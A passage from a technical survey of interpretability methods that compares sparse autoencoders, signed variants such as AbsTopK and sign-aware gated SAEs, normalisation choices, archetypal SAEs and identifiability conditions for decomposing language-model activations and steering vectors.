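A share of about half is unsurprising, since swapping the two answers would reverse every sign. It also doesn't show that ordinary activations contain negative amounts of anything. The argument assumes that they don't, and shows that this assumption fails for differences between activations.

Excluding negative coefficients can also produce spurious positive ones. Latent 14004 was strongly active on the non-corrigible answers but not on the corrigible ones, so the steering vector points away from it. Latent 3517 was rarely active on either set of answers, but the two latents have a cosine similarity of −0.82, so moving one unit away from the first also means moving 0.82 units towards the second. When the researchers ran the steering vector through the SAE, latent 14004 got a coefficient of zero and latent 3517 got a positive one.

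The other reason is that steering vectors are much shorter than the activations the SAE was trained on. The encoder computes ReLU(Wx + c), so when x is small, the learned offsets c dominate. Mayne and colleagues showed this by running a vector of zeros through the SAE. The two strongest latents had coefficients of 89.06 and 35.94. For the corrigibility vector, the same two latents were strongest, with coefficients of 95.04 and 36.34, so the decomposition mostly described the encoder's offsets.

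Making the steering vector longer doesn't fix this. Ordinary activations share a component, present for every prompt, that has a strongly negative overlap with what the top latent detects. The latent's large positive offset normally cancels this component. The subtraction that produces a steering vector removes the component but not the encoder's offset, and scaling the vector can't restore the component.

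A search such as gradient pursuit avoids the problem with the offsets because it doesn't use the encoder, but it still needs to allow negative coefficients. Mayne and colleagues suggest using the difference between the two separate decompositions as the interpretation. The SAE then receives only normal activations, and the final coefficients can have either sign. But both decompositions contribute errors, and the researchers hadn't yet tested whether a vector rebuilt this way still steers the model.

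Even if a decomposition gets the signs right, we may not know what a steering vector does. Adding (0, −1) to (0, 1) removes legal language, but (0, 0) has no legal language to remove, so adding the same vector there may instead activate a different feature that points the other way. Mayne and colleagues suggest that the interpretation of a steering vector may therefore depend on the activation it is added to.

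### AbsTopK

Zhu and colleagues' alternative, AbsTopK, keeps the k values with the largest absolute size, together with their signs. It follows from the same reasoning as TopK. Given the encoder's values u, we look for coefficients z that minimise

½‖u − z‖², with at most k non-zero entries

Keeping a value adds nothing to the error, and dropping uᵢ adds ½uᵢ², so the best choice is to drop the values closest to zero. TopK comes from the same problem with the extra condition z ≥ 0. For the values 2, 0.9, 0.3 and −0.5 with k = 3, TopK returns 2, 0.9, 0.3 and 0. AbsTopK returns 2, 0.9, 0 and −0.5, which is closer to the original values with the same number of active latents.

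Zhu and colleagues trained AbsTopK, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs on four language models. AbsTopK had the lowest reconstruction error at most sparsity levels. Some advantage is expected, because the best signed fit can't be worse than the best non-negative one for the same dictionary and k. All the SAEs for a given model also had the same number of latents, although one signed latent can represent two opposite directions, which would take two non-negative latents.

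They also used the SAEs to make models refuse harmful requests. On layer 18 of Qwen3-4B, the results on HarmBench, which tests this, and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, were:

| Method | HarmBench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 17.0 | 77.3 |
| TopK | 78.2 | 75.2 |
| JumpReLU | 79.1 | 75.0 |
| AbsTopK | 81.3 | 75.9 |
| Difference-in-means | 80.6 | 75.8 |

Zhu and colleagues compared the methods on two layers each of Qwen3-4B and Gemma-2-2B. AbsTopK beat the other SAEs on both tests in all four settings, though sometimes by less than a point. Difference-in-means had a better HarmBench score than AbsTopK in three of the four.

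In Zhu and colleagues' own results, which cover eight layers, AbsTopK came first at every layer on only two of the wider set of six benchmarks, so the claim that it outperforms the other SAEs across the set is too strong. One of the two measures whether removing latents stops a classifier from relying on a spurious cue, such as gender when it should identify a profession. The other measures whether removing the latents for one concept leaves other concepts unaffected. Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, left both benchmarks out of their evaluation because a recent audit had questioned the benchmarks' reliability.

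### Sign-aware gated SAEs

Wieciech and colleagues started from the gated SAE, which decides separately whether a latent is active and how large its coefficient is. The sparsity penalty applies only to the first decision, so it doesn't shrink the coefficients. Their version allows both signs. For a latent with part d, it computes the overlap t = d·(x − b) and a gate value αt + β. The coefficient is then

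- gt + m if the gate value is above δ
- gt − m if the gate value is below −δ
- 0 otherwise

Here α, β, g, m and δ are learned numbers, and an extra ReLU prevents a coefficient from having the wrong sign. With α = g = 1, β = m = 0 and δ = 0.5, overlaps of 2, −0.9 and 0.3 become 2, −0.9 and 0. A signed L1 penalty with the same cut-off would give 1.5, −0.4 and 0. (The original design had separate thresholds and scales for each sign, but the simpler version did at least as well.)

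The loss includes a term for a second reconstruction, made from the gate values alone, which trains the gates to open at the right times. Without this term, only about two latents were active per token and 98% were dead.

The clearest test used artificial data with 128 signed features in 512 dimensions. For each SAE, the researchers calculated what factor its coefficients must be multiplied by to best match the true amounts. A perfect SAE would have a factor of 1 for both signs.

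| SAE | Latents | Squared error | Factor for positive amounts | Factor for negative amounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated, non-negative | 128 | 0.0130 | 0.59 | −0.05 |
| Gated, non-negative | 256 | 0.0100 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| Signed, with L1-type shrinkage | 128 | 0.0111 | 1.24 | 1.26 |
| Sign-aware gated | 128 | 0.0100 | 1.04 | 1.06 |

In the second row, sign splitting with twice as many latents let non-negative SAEs recover the amounts about as well as signed latents did. The third row shows that allowing negative values is not enough if the penalty still shrinks them.

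These data are ideal for signed SAEs because every feature has two directions. They also contain little interference. In a different test, the researchers placed 16 opposed pairs of features in only two dimensions. When two or more pairs were active together, fewer than 5% of the pairs had a single latent that represented both sides correctly.

On real activations, the advantage depended on which part of the model the activations came from. For the MLP output in the middle of Pythia-1B, with 32,768 latents and an L0 of 64, the sign-aware SAE explained 74.1% of the variance, the ordinary gated SAE 71.1% and AbsTopK 66.6%. So the non-negative gated SAE beat AbsTopK, one of the two signed SAEs, although the encoders also differed in other ways.

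Wieciech and colleagues then halved the number of latents in the sign-aware SAE but not in the gated one. Across six sites in Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B, the smaller SAE's explained variance ranged from 0.8 percentage points below the gated SAE's to 2.2 points above it. Merging pairs of latents could explain this saving, but so could having fewer dead latents. At the MLP output in Pythia-1B, about 74% of the gated SAE's latents were dead, which left roughly 8,600 in use, compared with over 16,000 in the smaller sign-aware SAE. Having fewer dead latents is a benefit, but it isn't evidence that the model's features come in opposite pairs.

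With equal numbers of latents, the sign-aware SAE gained 1.3 to 1.7 points on the two MLP outputs. It did slightly worse on both attention outputs and about equally well on the residual stream.

The saving in parameters is also weak evidence of how common opposites are. If a fraction p of the features belongs to opposite pairs, a signed dictionary needs 1 − p/2 times as many latents as a non-negative one. For 1,000 features of which 200 form pairs, that is 900 latents. Each signed latent in the original design needs three extra numbers, so with d dimensions the signed dictionary saves parameters overall once p exceeds 6/(d + 3), or about 0.3% for these models. This threshold is low because three numbers add little to the size of each latent. If 1% of features have opposites, the dictionary shrinks by only 0.5%.

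### Are the two sides really opposites?

Wieciech and colleagues tested this by sampling 150 latents that took both positive and negative values. Two language models described the text on which each side was active, without knowing which method the latents came from, and judged how the two sides were related. Among the 135 latents on which the judges agreed, only two (1.5%) had sides with opposite meanings. About 64% had unrelated sides, compared with 65% for random pairs of sides. The results for AbsTopK were similar.

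The judges may have missed some opposites. Their agreement was only moderate, and both could at least partially interpret the two sides of only 36% of the latents. But they identified all four clear opposites included as a check, so they would probably have noticed if there were many obvious ones.

This happens because training to minimize the loss favors sharing a direction between two features whenever this adds little error, whatever the features mean. For two features that never occur together, have equal strength and are equally common, the best shared part loses a fraction (1 + c)/2 of their squared length, where c is their cosine similarity and is zero or negative. If they point in exactly opposite directions, nothing is lost. If French and legal language never occurred together, the part (0.71, −0.71) could represent both, with positive coefficients for French and negative ones for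 legal language. French at (1, 0) would become (0.5, −0.5), losing half its squared length. An SAE with too few latents might still learn this poor fit.

An intervention gave more favourable results. The researchers set a latent's coefficient to a high positive value and then to a high negative one, and compared how next-token probabilities changed. They scored each latent by the negative of the correlation between the two sets of changes, so 1 means exactly opposite effects. The sign-aware latents averaged 0.83. Random directions scored between −0.35 and −0.49, because pushing either way disrupted the model similarly. Pairs of nearly opposite latents from a gated SAE also had negative scores.

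A signed latent can therefore be a useful control in both directions, but its negative side need not be the opposite of its label. If the positive side responds to French and the negative side to recipes, turning the coefficient down could make French less likely and cooking words more likely.

### Can non-negative methods work around the problem?

When coefficients can't be negative, a natural response is to add antonyms to a dictionary of words, such as "cold" if it already contains "hot". Some words, such as "tiger", have no antonym. Where one exists, it helps only to the extent that the two vectors point in opposite directions, and antonyms often have similar vectors because people use them in similar contexts. Suppose "hot" is (0.8, 0.6) and "cold" is (0.8, −0.6), where the first entry stands for temperature in general. The best non-negative fit to (0, −1), a pure shift towards cold,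 is 0.6 units of "cold", which leaves 64% of the squared length unexplained.

Adding the negative of every part covers every signed combination, but it is equivalent to allowing negative coefficients, including those for "tiger". An SAE that learns its own parts can use a second latent only where it is needed to fit the data. Each side then gets its own label, which matters if most pairs of sides are unrelated. However, the SAE may not learn the second side, as happened with the artificial data when it had only 128 latents.

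Semi-NMF allows parts to have negative entries but keeps their coefficients non-negative, so it still needs separate parts for the two directions of a signed axis. If (1, −1) is a part, the dictionary needs another way to produce (−1, 1). The same is true of ordinary SAEs.

### Choosing the signs

NMF's constraints match activations after a ReLU, which are non-negative. To find which concepts are present in the residual stream, I would use non-negative coefficients, parts whose entries can be positive or negative, and a learned offset. A variable with two directions will then usually need two latents, and a zero on one of them may mean that the variable is neutral or that it has the opposite value.

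Signed coefficients are necessary for steering vectors and other differences between activations, such as the change from one prompt to another. The most defensible way to get them is to decompose both activations and subtract one set of coefficients from the other. Signed SAEs are also a reasonable choice for compressing activations with few latents, or for steering in both directions. But each sign needs its own label and test. A coefficient of −2 on a latent called "French" shouldn't count as evidence about French until someone has checked which inputs give that latent negative coefficients.

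## What does normalisation do to the attributions?

Papers on decomposition use "normalised" for at least four operations: rescaling the activations before decomposing them, fixing every part to length one, making the coefficients of each activation sum to one, and building every part as a weighted average of real activations. These are easy to confuse because a method can combine several of them, but they affect the coefficients differently. For example, fixing every part to length one gives the coefficients a common unit, while making the coefficients sum to one can remove all information about how strong an activation is.

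### Rescaling the activations

Under an L1 penalty, multiplying every activation by the same number changes how much the coefficients shrink relative to their size. In the earlier example, a penalty weight of 0.2 turned a true amount of 1 into 0.9. If we first multiply the activations by 10, the same penalty turns 10 into 9.9, which is 0.99 in the original units. Readers can therefore infer little from a penalty weight unless they also know the scale of the activations.

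Some methods rescale each activation separately to length one, as SpLiCE does with image embeddings. The activations (0.1, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0) then all become (1, 0), and no later step can recover their original lengths. This is acceptable for CLIP, which compares embeddings by their angle, but it would be a poor choice for measuring how strongly a network represents French.

Standardisation subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation. The subtraction only moves the zero point, but the division changes the angles between activations. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 for the first coordinate and 0.1 for the second. Ignoring the means, the activation (1, 0.1), which is almost pure French, becomes (1, 1), which a sparse method will attribute to both French and legal text.

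Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, object to this division for language models because the coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary. Rotating the stream would give different standard deviations, and so a different decomposition. They recommend subtracting the mean without rescaling the coordinates.

### Parts of length one

Suppose a dictionary uses 3 units of a part d to reconstruct an activation. If we make the part ten times longer and the coefficient ten times smaller, the contribution stays the same, since 0.3 × 10d = 3d, but the L1 penalty falls to a tenth. A sparse autoencoder can do this because dividing a latent's encoder weights and offset by 10 also divides its coefficients by 10. Training can repeat this rescaling indefinitely, so the penalty can approach zero without switching off any latents.

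Fixing every part to length one prevents training from lowering the penalty by shrinking activations and lengthening the parts to compensate. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) gives the same reason for the constraint. Templeton and colleagues' penalty also prevents this because it multiplies each activation by the length of its part, so an activation of 3 on a part of length 1 gets the same penalty as an activation of 0.3 on a part of length 10.

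TopK has no L1 penalty to get around, but the lengths of the parts still matter, because a latent could be selected just for having a short part that needs a large coefficient.

When each part has length one, a coefficient of 3 means that the part contributes a vector of length 3 to the activation. This makes the sizes of the contributions comparable, but it doesn't put the concepts on a common scale. A part for French might reach 3 on any French sentence, while a part for legal language never exceeds 0.5, even on a contract. A coefficient of 3 would then indicate ordinary French and 0.5 would indicate extremely legal language, so a reader also needs to know each part's usual range.

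### Weights that sum to one

If the coefficients are non-negative and sum to one, the reconstruction is a weighted average of the parts. With the example dictionary, it must lie in the triangle with corners at e1 (French), e2 (legal language) and e3 (French legal text). The triangle doesn't include the origin, so weak activations are out of reach. The best fits for three amounts of pure French are:

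| Activation | Weight on e1 | Weight on e2 | Weight on e3 | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 | (0.55, 0.45) | 0.41 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 |

The weakest activation contains a little French and no legal language, yet legal language gets 45% of the weight. The squared error is about 40 times the activation's squared length, so a reconstruction of zero would have been much closer. The other two activations have identical weights although one is twice as strong as the other, and only the error distinguishes them.

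Adding a part that consists of zeros solves the first problem, because (0.1, 0) can then be 0.1 of e1 and 0.9 of the zero part. Making the parts longer helps with the second problem. With parts at (2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 0), the activation (1, 0) has a weight of 0.5 on French, meaning it is half as French as the strongest example. But a text at (2, 2), which is as French and as legal as possible, still can't be represented, because more weight on one concept leaves less for the others. Weights that sum to one therefore suit alternatives, such as cat or dog, better than concepts that can occur together.

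One advantage of weights that sum to one is that, unlike ordinary non-negative coefficients, they don't depend on where the origin is. If we add the same vector to the activation and to every part, the weights stay the same, because the weighted average of the parts moves by exactly that vector.

### Percentages of an overlapping sum

A simpler way to get percentages is to fit ordinary coefficients and divide them by their total afterwards. For e1 + e3 this gives 50% each, but it is hard to say what they are percentages of. The sum is (1.71, 0.71), and its squared length is

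‖e1 + e3‖² = ‖e1‖² + ‖e3‖² + 2(e1 · e3) = 1 + 1 + 1.41 = 3.41

The last term exists because the two parts overlap, and it belongs to neither of them. If we count only each part's own squared length, each gets a 29% share and the remaining 41% is unassigned. If we instead count how much the squared length falls when we remove a part, each gets 71%, and the shares add up to 141%.

Splitting the overlap equally makes the shares always sum to 100%, but it is one of several conventions. For 2·e1 + e3, the share of e1 is 67% by coefficients, 80% by the parts' own squared lengths, and 69% with the overlap split equally. An equal split can also produce negative shares when both coefficients are positive. In e1 + 2·e4, where e4 is the opposite of e3, e1 has a share of −19% and e4 has 119%.

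A percentage attribution needs a stated measure, even when the parts are perpendicular and have no overlap to divide. For example, if e1 is the French direction, 2·e1 + e2 is 67% French by coefficients but 80% French by squared length.

Percentages can also hide how much the decomposition leaves out. Dividing the J-space coefficients by their total, for example, would make them add up to 100%, even though they account for at most a tenth of the activation's variance. Reporting the coefficients themselves, along with the lengths of the parts and of the error, is safer.

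### A measured case

*TRACE* (Fan, Zhang and Cheng, 2026) compares sum-to-one weights with unconstrained ones in causal representation learning, which tries to recover the hidden variables behind data and how they affect each other. It covers systems that change gradually, such as a person going from walking to running, and models each intermediate state as a mixture of a few pure mechanisms. Its method learns the mechanisms from labelled pure examples, then estimates the mixture at each moment by least squares. The data are not network activations, but the true weights are known for the artificial data.

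On transitions the model had not seen in training, the correlation with the true weights was 0.956 with the constraint and 0.971 without it. The unconstrained method gave negative weights at 18% of the time steps. Fan and colleagues prefer the constraint because a negative amount of running makes no sense and the loss of accuracy is small.

That trade-off is reasonable if someone has to read the weights, but the negative values were useful too. None was below −0.10, which shows roughly how large the errors were. The constrained weights also contain errors, but no impossible values reveal them. Fan and colleagues also suggest measuring interpretability by counting invalid weights, but a constrained method is certain to get a perfect score on that measure.

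Correlation can also miss errors, since it doesn't change if every weight is compressed towards the middle. The constrained weights ranged from 0.03 to 0.86 and the unconstrained ones from −0.10 to 1.01. In another experiment, Fan and colleagues found that the raw weights had the right shape over time but too small a range, and they corrected the range using moments when the system was known to be in a pure state.

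The same study shows that shares can be less accurate when parts overlap. Fan and colleagues trained a model with redundant copies of some mechanisms. The shares' correlation with the true weights was 0.553 for transitions that involved a copied mechanism and 0.966 for those that didn't. The combined dynamics were still accurate, because any split between two identical mechanisms gives the same total.

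Even without exact copies, the total can be almost perfect while the shares are badly wrong. With eight hidden variables, the correlation for simple transitions fell from 0.979 with five active mechanisms to 0.462 with eight, because the mechanisms' effects became harder to tell apart. The correlation for the combined dynamics never fell below 0.988.

### Parts built from data

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, apply a sum-to-one rule to the dictionary instead of the coefficients. They write it as

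D = WA

Here the activations are the rows of A and the parts are the rows of D. Each row of W contains non-negative weights that sum to one, so each part is a weighted average of real activations. The idea comes from archetypal analysis, which Cutler and Breiman introduced in 1994. Their method also requires each data point to be a weighted average of the archetypes, but archetypal SAEs drop this requirement. Their coefficients are sparse and non-negative, as usual, but need not sum to one, so (2, 0) can still contain twice as much French as (1, 0).

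Every part must then lie in the convex hull of the data, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the activations. Any non-negative combination of parts therefore lies in the data's cone, the set of all non-negative combinations of activations. No part can point outside this cone or be longer than the longest activation.

The hull doesn't guarantee that a part represents one concept. The average of French at (1, 0) and legal language at (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), which points along e3, so the rule allows the false merge described earlier. The rule can also exclude the correct part. Suppose French occurs only in documents with some legal language, and the activations are (1, 1), (1, 0.5) and (0, 1). No average of them points along (1, 0), so the dictionary can't contain pure French.

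*HiPACE* (2026) makes a similar point about families of related concepts. It argues heuristically that if the part for one specific concept has to be an average of real activations, that part picks up pieces of its sibling concepts. The paper assumes this contamination rather than deriving it, and the predicted effect disappears as the family grows.

### The reported gain in stability

Training an ordinary SAE twice on the same data can produce rather different dictionaries, and Fel, Lubana and colleagues hoped that the hull would prevent this. They could not build each part from hundreds of millions of activations, so they first reduced the data to 32,000 cluster centres with k-means. They also let each part move a small distance from the averages of these centres, which improves reconstruction but weakens the guarantee.

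They measured stability by matching the parts of two dictionaries one to one and averaging the cosine similarities, with 1 as the maximum. For dictionaries of 2,000 parts on DINOv2, an image model trained without labels, they report:

| Method | Stability | Explained variance | Highest cosine between two parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 0.542 | 89.5% | 0.728 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.925 | 67.4% | 0.999 |
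| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.927 | 89.3% | 0.973 |

The archetypal SAE seems to combine the stability of semi-NMF with the accuracy of TopK. However, the cosine of 0.973 in the last column means that at least two of its parts are nearly the same, so the amount of an activation's content assigned to each may be close to arbitrary.

The paper also proves a bound on how far two archetypal dictionaries can differ. The bound has two terms, and only the first shrinks to zero as the two datasets become identical. The second is at least as large as the maximum distance the hull alone allows between any two dictionaries built from the data, so the bound gives no reason to expect two training runs to agree.

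### Shared starting points

Brzozowski and Chung attribute the gain to how training starts. The standard implementation sets W to the identity matrix, so every part starts as one of the cluster centres. All runs use the same centres and therefore begin with identical dictionaries, whereas ordinary SAEs usually begin with random ones. High agreement after training may only mean that the parts changed little.

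They therefore distinguish stability, which is agreement at the end of training, from stabilisation, in which runs with different starting points move towards the same answer. To test for stabilisation, they trained pairs of SAEs on Pythia-160M, a small language model, and tracked the average cosine distance from each part to its nearest counterpart in the other dictionary. With the shared start, the distance between archetypal dictionaries was about zero throughout. With random starts, it fell from 0.88 to about 0.35 after 50 million tokens, compared with about 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs, so the hull seems to have slowed convergence.

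In a second experiment, Brzozowski and Chung kept the shared start and removed the hull. They used DINOv2 activations from pictures of rabbits, following the original authors' public example, and also tested Pythia-160M. They measured the distance between dictionaries after one-to-one matching, so a lower value means greater stability.

| Method | DINOv2 distance | DINOv2 explained variance | Pythia distance | Pythia explained variance |
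|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 57.3% | 0.200 | 93.7% |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 54.2% | 0.170 | 75.8% |
| Archetypal without the hull, shared start | 0.068 | 57.0% | 0.112 | 91.4% |
| TopK, shared start | 0.068 | 57.0% | 0.112 | 91.4% |

The last two rows are identical because an archetypal SAE without the hull is an ordinary TopK SAE initialised with k-means, so they count as one result. The shared initialisation alone produced more agreement than the full archetypal method, and the hull greatly reduced accuracy on the language model.

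Brzozowski and Chung also criticise using cosine similarity on data that are not centred on zero. The parts (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but after subtracting their mean of (10, 0), they point in opposite directions. Centring reduced the average cosine between two cluster centres from 0.36 for Pythia and 0.30 for DINOv2 to almost exactly zero. Dictionaries that stay near the mean will therefore look more alike than they are.

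It is uncertain how much this affected the published results. Fel, Lubana and colleagues write that they standardised their data, which would have removed the mean, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public example or the accompanying code library. Their own experiments centre the data, so the case against the hull doesn't depend on whether the original data were standardised.

### What the ablation leaves standing

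The experiments cover only one class of images and one layer of one language model, with default settings. Brzozowski and Chung acknowledge that longer training might change how the methods rank. They don't dispute that archetypal parts stay close to real data, or that this may make the parts easier to interpret. Starting from k-means also takes little compute and gives similar dictionaries across repeated runs. But that similarity is weak evidence that the parts are right, and a better test would give each run its own clustering.

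Two other results from the original paper also remain. In one test, Fel, Lubana and colleagues made collages of four objects each, drawn from sets of 9 to 20, and checked whether some part detected each object. On DINOv2, average accuracy was 0.948 for archetypal SAEs without relaxation and 0.814 for TopK. With a set of 20 objects, a part that was never active would be right 80% of the time, so the TopK score is poor and the difference is substantial.

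The other test looked for parts that match the directions an image classifier uses for its classes. For the classifier ConvNeXt and dictionaries of about 32,000 parts, the average best match was 0.17 for TopK, 0.40 for the strict hull and 0.56 for the version with the most freedom to leave the hull. The loosest version should not have come first if the hull were responsible for the improvement. The k-means start could explain some of the gain too, though nobody has reported a comparison that tests this.

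### Sums of weighted averages

When coefficients must sum to one, a higher weight on one concept leaves less for the others, which is wrong for a picture of something both brown and fluffy. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang et al., 2025) proposes grouping the concepts and making the weights sum to one only within each active group. A patch of an image might be mostly "rabbit" among the animals, mostly "brown" among the colours and mostly "fluffy" among the textures. The activation is then the sum of the three groups' weighted averages, and the weights add up to 3.

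They call this the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis, after the Minkowski sum, which is the set of all points we can get by adding one point from each of several shapes. If it is right, a concept corresponds to a point or region, its archetype, rather than to a direction that continues forever. There would then be a limit to how strongly an activation could express a concept such as "brown".

Attention gives some reason to expect this structure. Each head in an attention module computes a weighted average of vectors from different positions, with positive weights that sum to one, and the module outputs the sum of these averages. This doesn't imply that the network has fixed archetypes such as "rabbit", because the vectors that a head averages are different for every image. The residual stream also contains what the MLPs add.

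Fel, Wang and colleagues offer three observations from DINOv2, which they describe as preliminary:

- Straight lines between two activations soon leave the region where real activations lie, but paths through neighbouring activations stay close to it. Any curved set of data would show the same pattern, and a path through real activations can hardly stray far from them.
- Archetypal analysis with about ten archetypes per image reconstructed the activations at least as well as an SAE. This is impressive given its constraints, but the SAE had to use one dictionary for all images.
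- The archetypes formed clusters that tended to be active together, as groups would.

If we knew the groups, a weight would be a meaningful share, such as 70% rabbit among the animals. But Fel, Wang and colleagues also show that the activations of one layer generally don't determine the groups. Suppose the activations fill a rectangle from −2 to 2 horizontally and −1 to 1 vertically. A horizontal group with archetypes (−2, 0) and (2, 0) and a vertical group with archetypes (0, −1) and (0, 1) together produce exactly this rectangle. The rectangle stays the same if we replace the horizontal group with two smaller ones, each with archetypes (−1, 0) and (1, 0).

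The shares do change. Under the first account, the activation (1, 0) has 75% of its horizontal weight on the right-hand archetype. Under the second, it could have 75% in each small group, or 100% in one and 50% in the other. The same ambiguity arises with any convex shape, not just the rectangle, because every convex shape is the sum of two half-size copies of itself.

Even if we knew which archetypes belong together, their positions would not be fully determined. If two groups are always active, we can add a vector to every archetype in one group and subtract the same vector from every archetype in the other. This leaves all the activations and weights unchanged, but the archetypes' names may no longer fit their new positions.

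Fel, Wang and colleagues suggest looking for the missing information in earlier layers and in the attention weights, which show how much each position contributed to a head's average. But each weight belongs to a position in the image, so someone would still have to work out which concept each position supplied.

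## When do the constraints pick out a single answer?

A constraint can rule out many decompositions of an activation and still leave more than one. Mathematicians have worked out conditions under which only one remains, and these depend on whether the dictionary is known in advance. If it is, as in SpLiCE, only the coefficients have to be found. Matrix factorisation and sparse autoencoders have to find the dictionary too, so guaranteeing a single answer requires much stronger assumptions.

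### When the dictionary is known

The simplest guarantee uses a dictionary's mutual coherence μ, which is the largest absolute cosine between any two of its parts. Suppose an activation is exactly a sum of k parts. If

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

then every other decomposition of that activation needs more than k parts, so this one is the unique sparsest.

To see why, suppose the activation has two different decompositions. Subtracting one from the other gives a combination of parts that adds up to zero, such as e1 + e2 − 1.41·e3 in the earlier example. If this combination has s parts, the other s − 1 must cancel the one with the largest coefficient, and each can cancel at most a fraction μ of it. So (s − 1)μ is at least 1, which means s is at least 1 + 1/μ. The two decompositions together contain at least s parts, so if one has fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 parts, the other must have more than that.

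The guarantee covers very little when parts overlap. At μ = 0.5 the limit is 1.5, so the guarantee applies only to activations with a single active part. The TopK dictionary in the archetypal SAE study had two parts with a cosine of 0.728, which also limits the guarantee to one active part. Better training could not help much, because even 4,096 parts spread as evenly as possible in 768 dimensions have a coherence of at least 0.033, which limits the guarantee to 15 active parts. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) trains SAEs of this size with 40 active parts.

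An activation outside the limit may still have a unique sparsest decomposition, because the bound is set by the worst possible arrangement of parts. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) uses a sharper condition based on the dictionary's spark, the smallest number of parts that can add up to zero with nonzero weights. If the spark is greater than 2k, no activation has two different decompositions with k parts or fewer. The spark of e1, e2 and e3 is 3, so the condition again guarantees uniqueness only for decompositions with one part. For 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, the spark is 769, so the guarantee extends to 384 parts. But a large trained dictionary has too many combinations of parts to check, and the guarantee requires a reconstruction error of exactly zero.

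Even a unique sparsest decomposition can be the wrong one, as in the false merge of French and legal language.

In some cases, non-negativity alone determines the decomposition. The only non-negative way to build (1, 0) from the three parts is to use e1 alone, since e2 and e3 would add to the second entry and no part could subtract from it. Non-negativity alone does not determine the decomposition of activations inside the cone, such as (1, 1).

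### Near-ties

Real reconstructions have errors, so nearly interchangeable parts make the answer almost as ambiguous as exact ties do. If two parts have a cosine of 0.99, using the wrong one leaves an error of only 2% of the squared length. SAEs routinely leave larger errors than that, so reconstruction error hardly determines which of the two the decomposition uses.

The restricted isometry property rules out such near-ties. It requires

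(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every sparse z, with δ well below 1. In other words, no small set of parts may nearly cancel. If the property holds for all combinations of up to 2k parts, and two decompositions with k parts each reconstruct an activation to within ε, their coefficients can differ by at most 2ε/√(1 − δ). The example dictionary fails the test, because e1 + e2 − 1.41·e3 has a squared coefficient length of 4 and adds up to nothing.

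A dictionary of 4,096 parts has too many combinations to check, so Nelson and colleagues test only combinations that the data produce, by pooling the parts that are active in two observed activations. They also prove that, for some dictionaries, every accurate sparse encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different parts on some inputs. Two training runs could therefore find the same dictionary but decompose the same activation into different parts.

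### Pure examples and scattering

If the dictionary is unknown, the easiest case is data with pure examples, where only one feature is active. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) calls data separable if it contains a pure example of every feature, and traces the idea to Donoho and Stodden (2003). With non-negative coefficients, every activation lies in the cone of the true parts. If no part lies inside the cone of the others, the pure examples lie along the edges of this cone, so we can identify the parts from the edges of the data.

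A method still has to choose the tightest cone that contains the data. Suppose the true parts are (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 1), and the data contain a pure example of each. The parts (1, 0) and (0, 1) also reproduce every activation with non-negative coefficients, because their cone contains the true one. NMF can return either pair, since both have zero error.

The argument fails for a different reason under superposition. The direction of e3 lies between those of e1 and e2, so a pure example of French legal text looks like a mixture and does not lie on an edge.

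Weaker conditions require the data to spread widely enough, instead of requiring pure examples. *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) describes Donoho and Stodden's version, in which the cone of the data must surround a round "ice-cream cone". With three parts, we can draw this as a triangle by ignoring each activation's strength and plotting only its shares of the three parts. The corners are where pure examples would lie. The round cone becomes the circle that touches the middle of each side, and the data must surround that circle.

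Suppose there are three concepts, every activation is 80% one concept and 20% another, and all six such mixtures occur. The data then surround the circle inscribed in the triangle whose corners are the pure concepts. That triangle is the smallest one containing the data, even though no activation is pure. With 60/40 mixtures, the data no longer surround the circle, and a triangle with 64% of the area also contains them. Each of its corners mixes two concepts and subtracts some of the third, so a method that looks for the smallest triangle will return the wrong components.

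In the three-part case, each concept must be absent from some activations and make up at least two-thirds of others. Language model activations probably don't meet a requirement like this, because the residual stream at a single token may represent the word, its grammatical role, the language and the topic, and "short" never occurs without "starts with S". Dorrell and colleagues point out that confirming a dataset meets a scattering condition is also often NP-hard.

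### A necessary and sufficient condition

Most conditions of this kind are only sufficient, so a dataset that fails them might still have a unique answer. Dorrell and colleagues prove what they believe is the first condition for a form of semi-NMF that is both necessary and sufficient. It concerns non-negative affine autoencoders, which reconstruct the data exactly using

z = Wx + c, with z ≥ 0, and x = Dz + b

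and which minimise the average of ‖z‖² plus a penalty on the squared weights. The data come from hidden sources, each with its own direction. The autoencoder recovers the sources if every hidden unit responds to at most one of them and every source has a unit.

The penalty on ‖z‖² is what separates the sources. Take two sources that average zero, range from −1 to 1 and have perpendicular directions. A unit that represents one source needs an offset of 1 to stay non-negative, so two such units have a squared offset cost of 1 + 1 = 2. The alternative is to rotate the units by 45°, so that one responds to the sources' sum and the other to their difference, each divided by √2. The rest of the cost stays the same, and the best choice depends on the shape of the data:

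| Shape of the data | Offset cost, one source per unit | Offset cost, mixed units | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square: both sources can be extreme at once | 2 | 4 | One source per unit |
| Diamond: each source is zero when the other is extreme | 2 | 1 | Mixed units |

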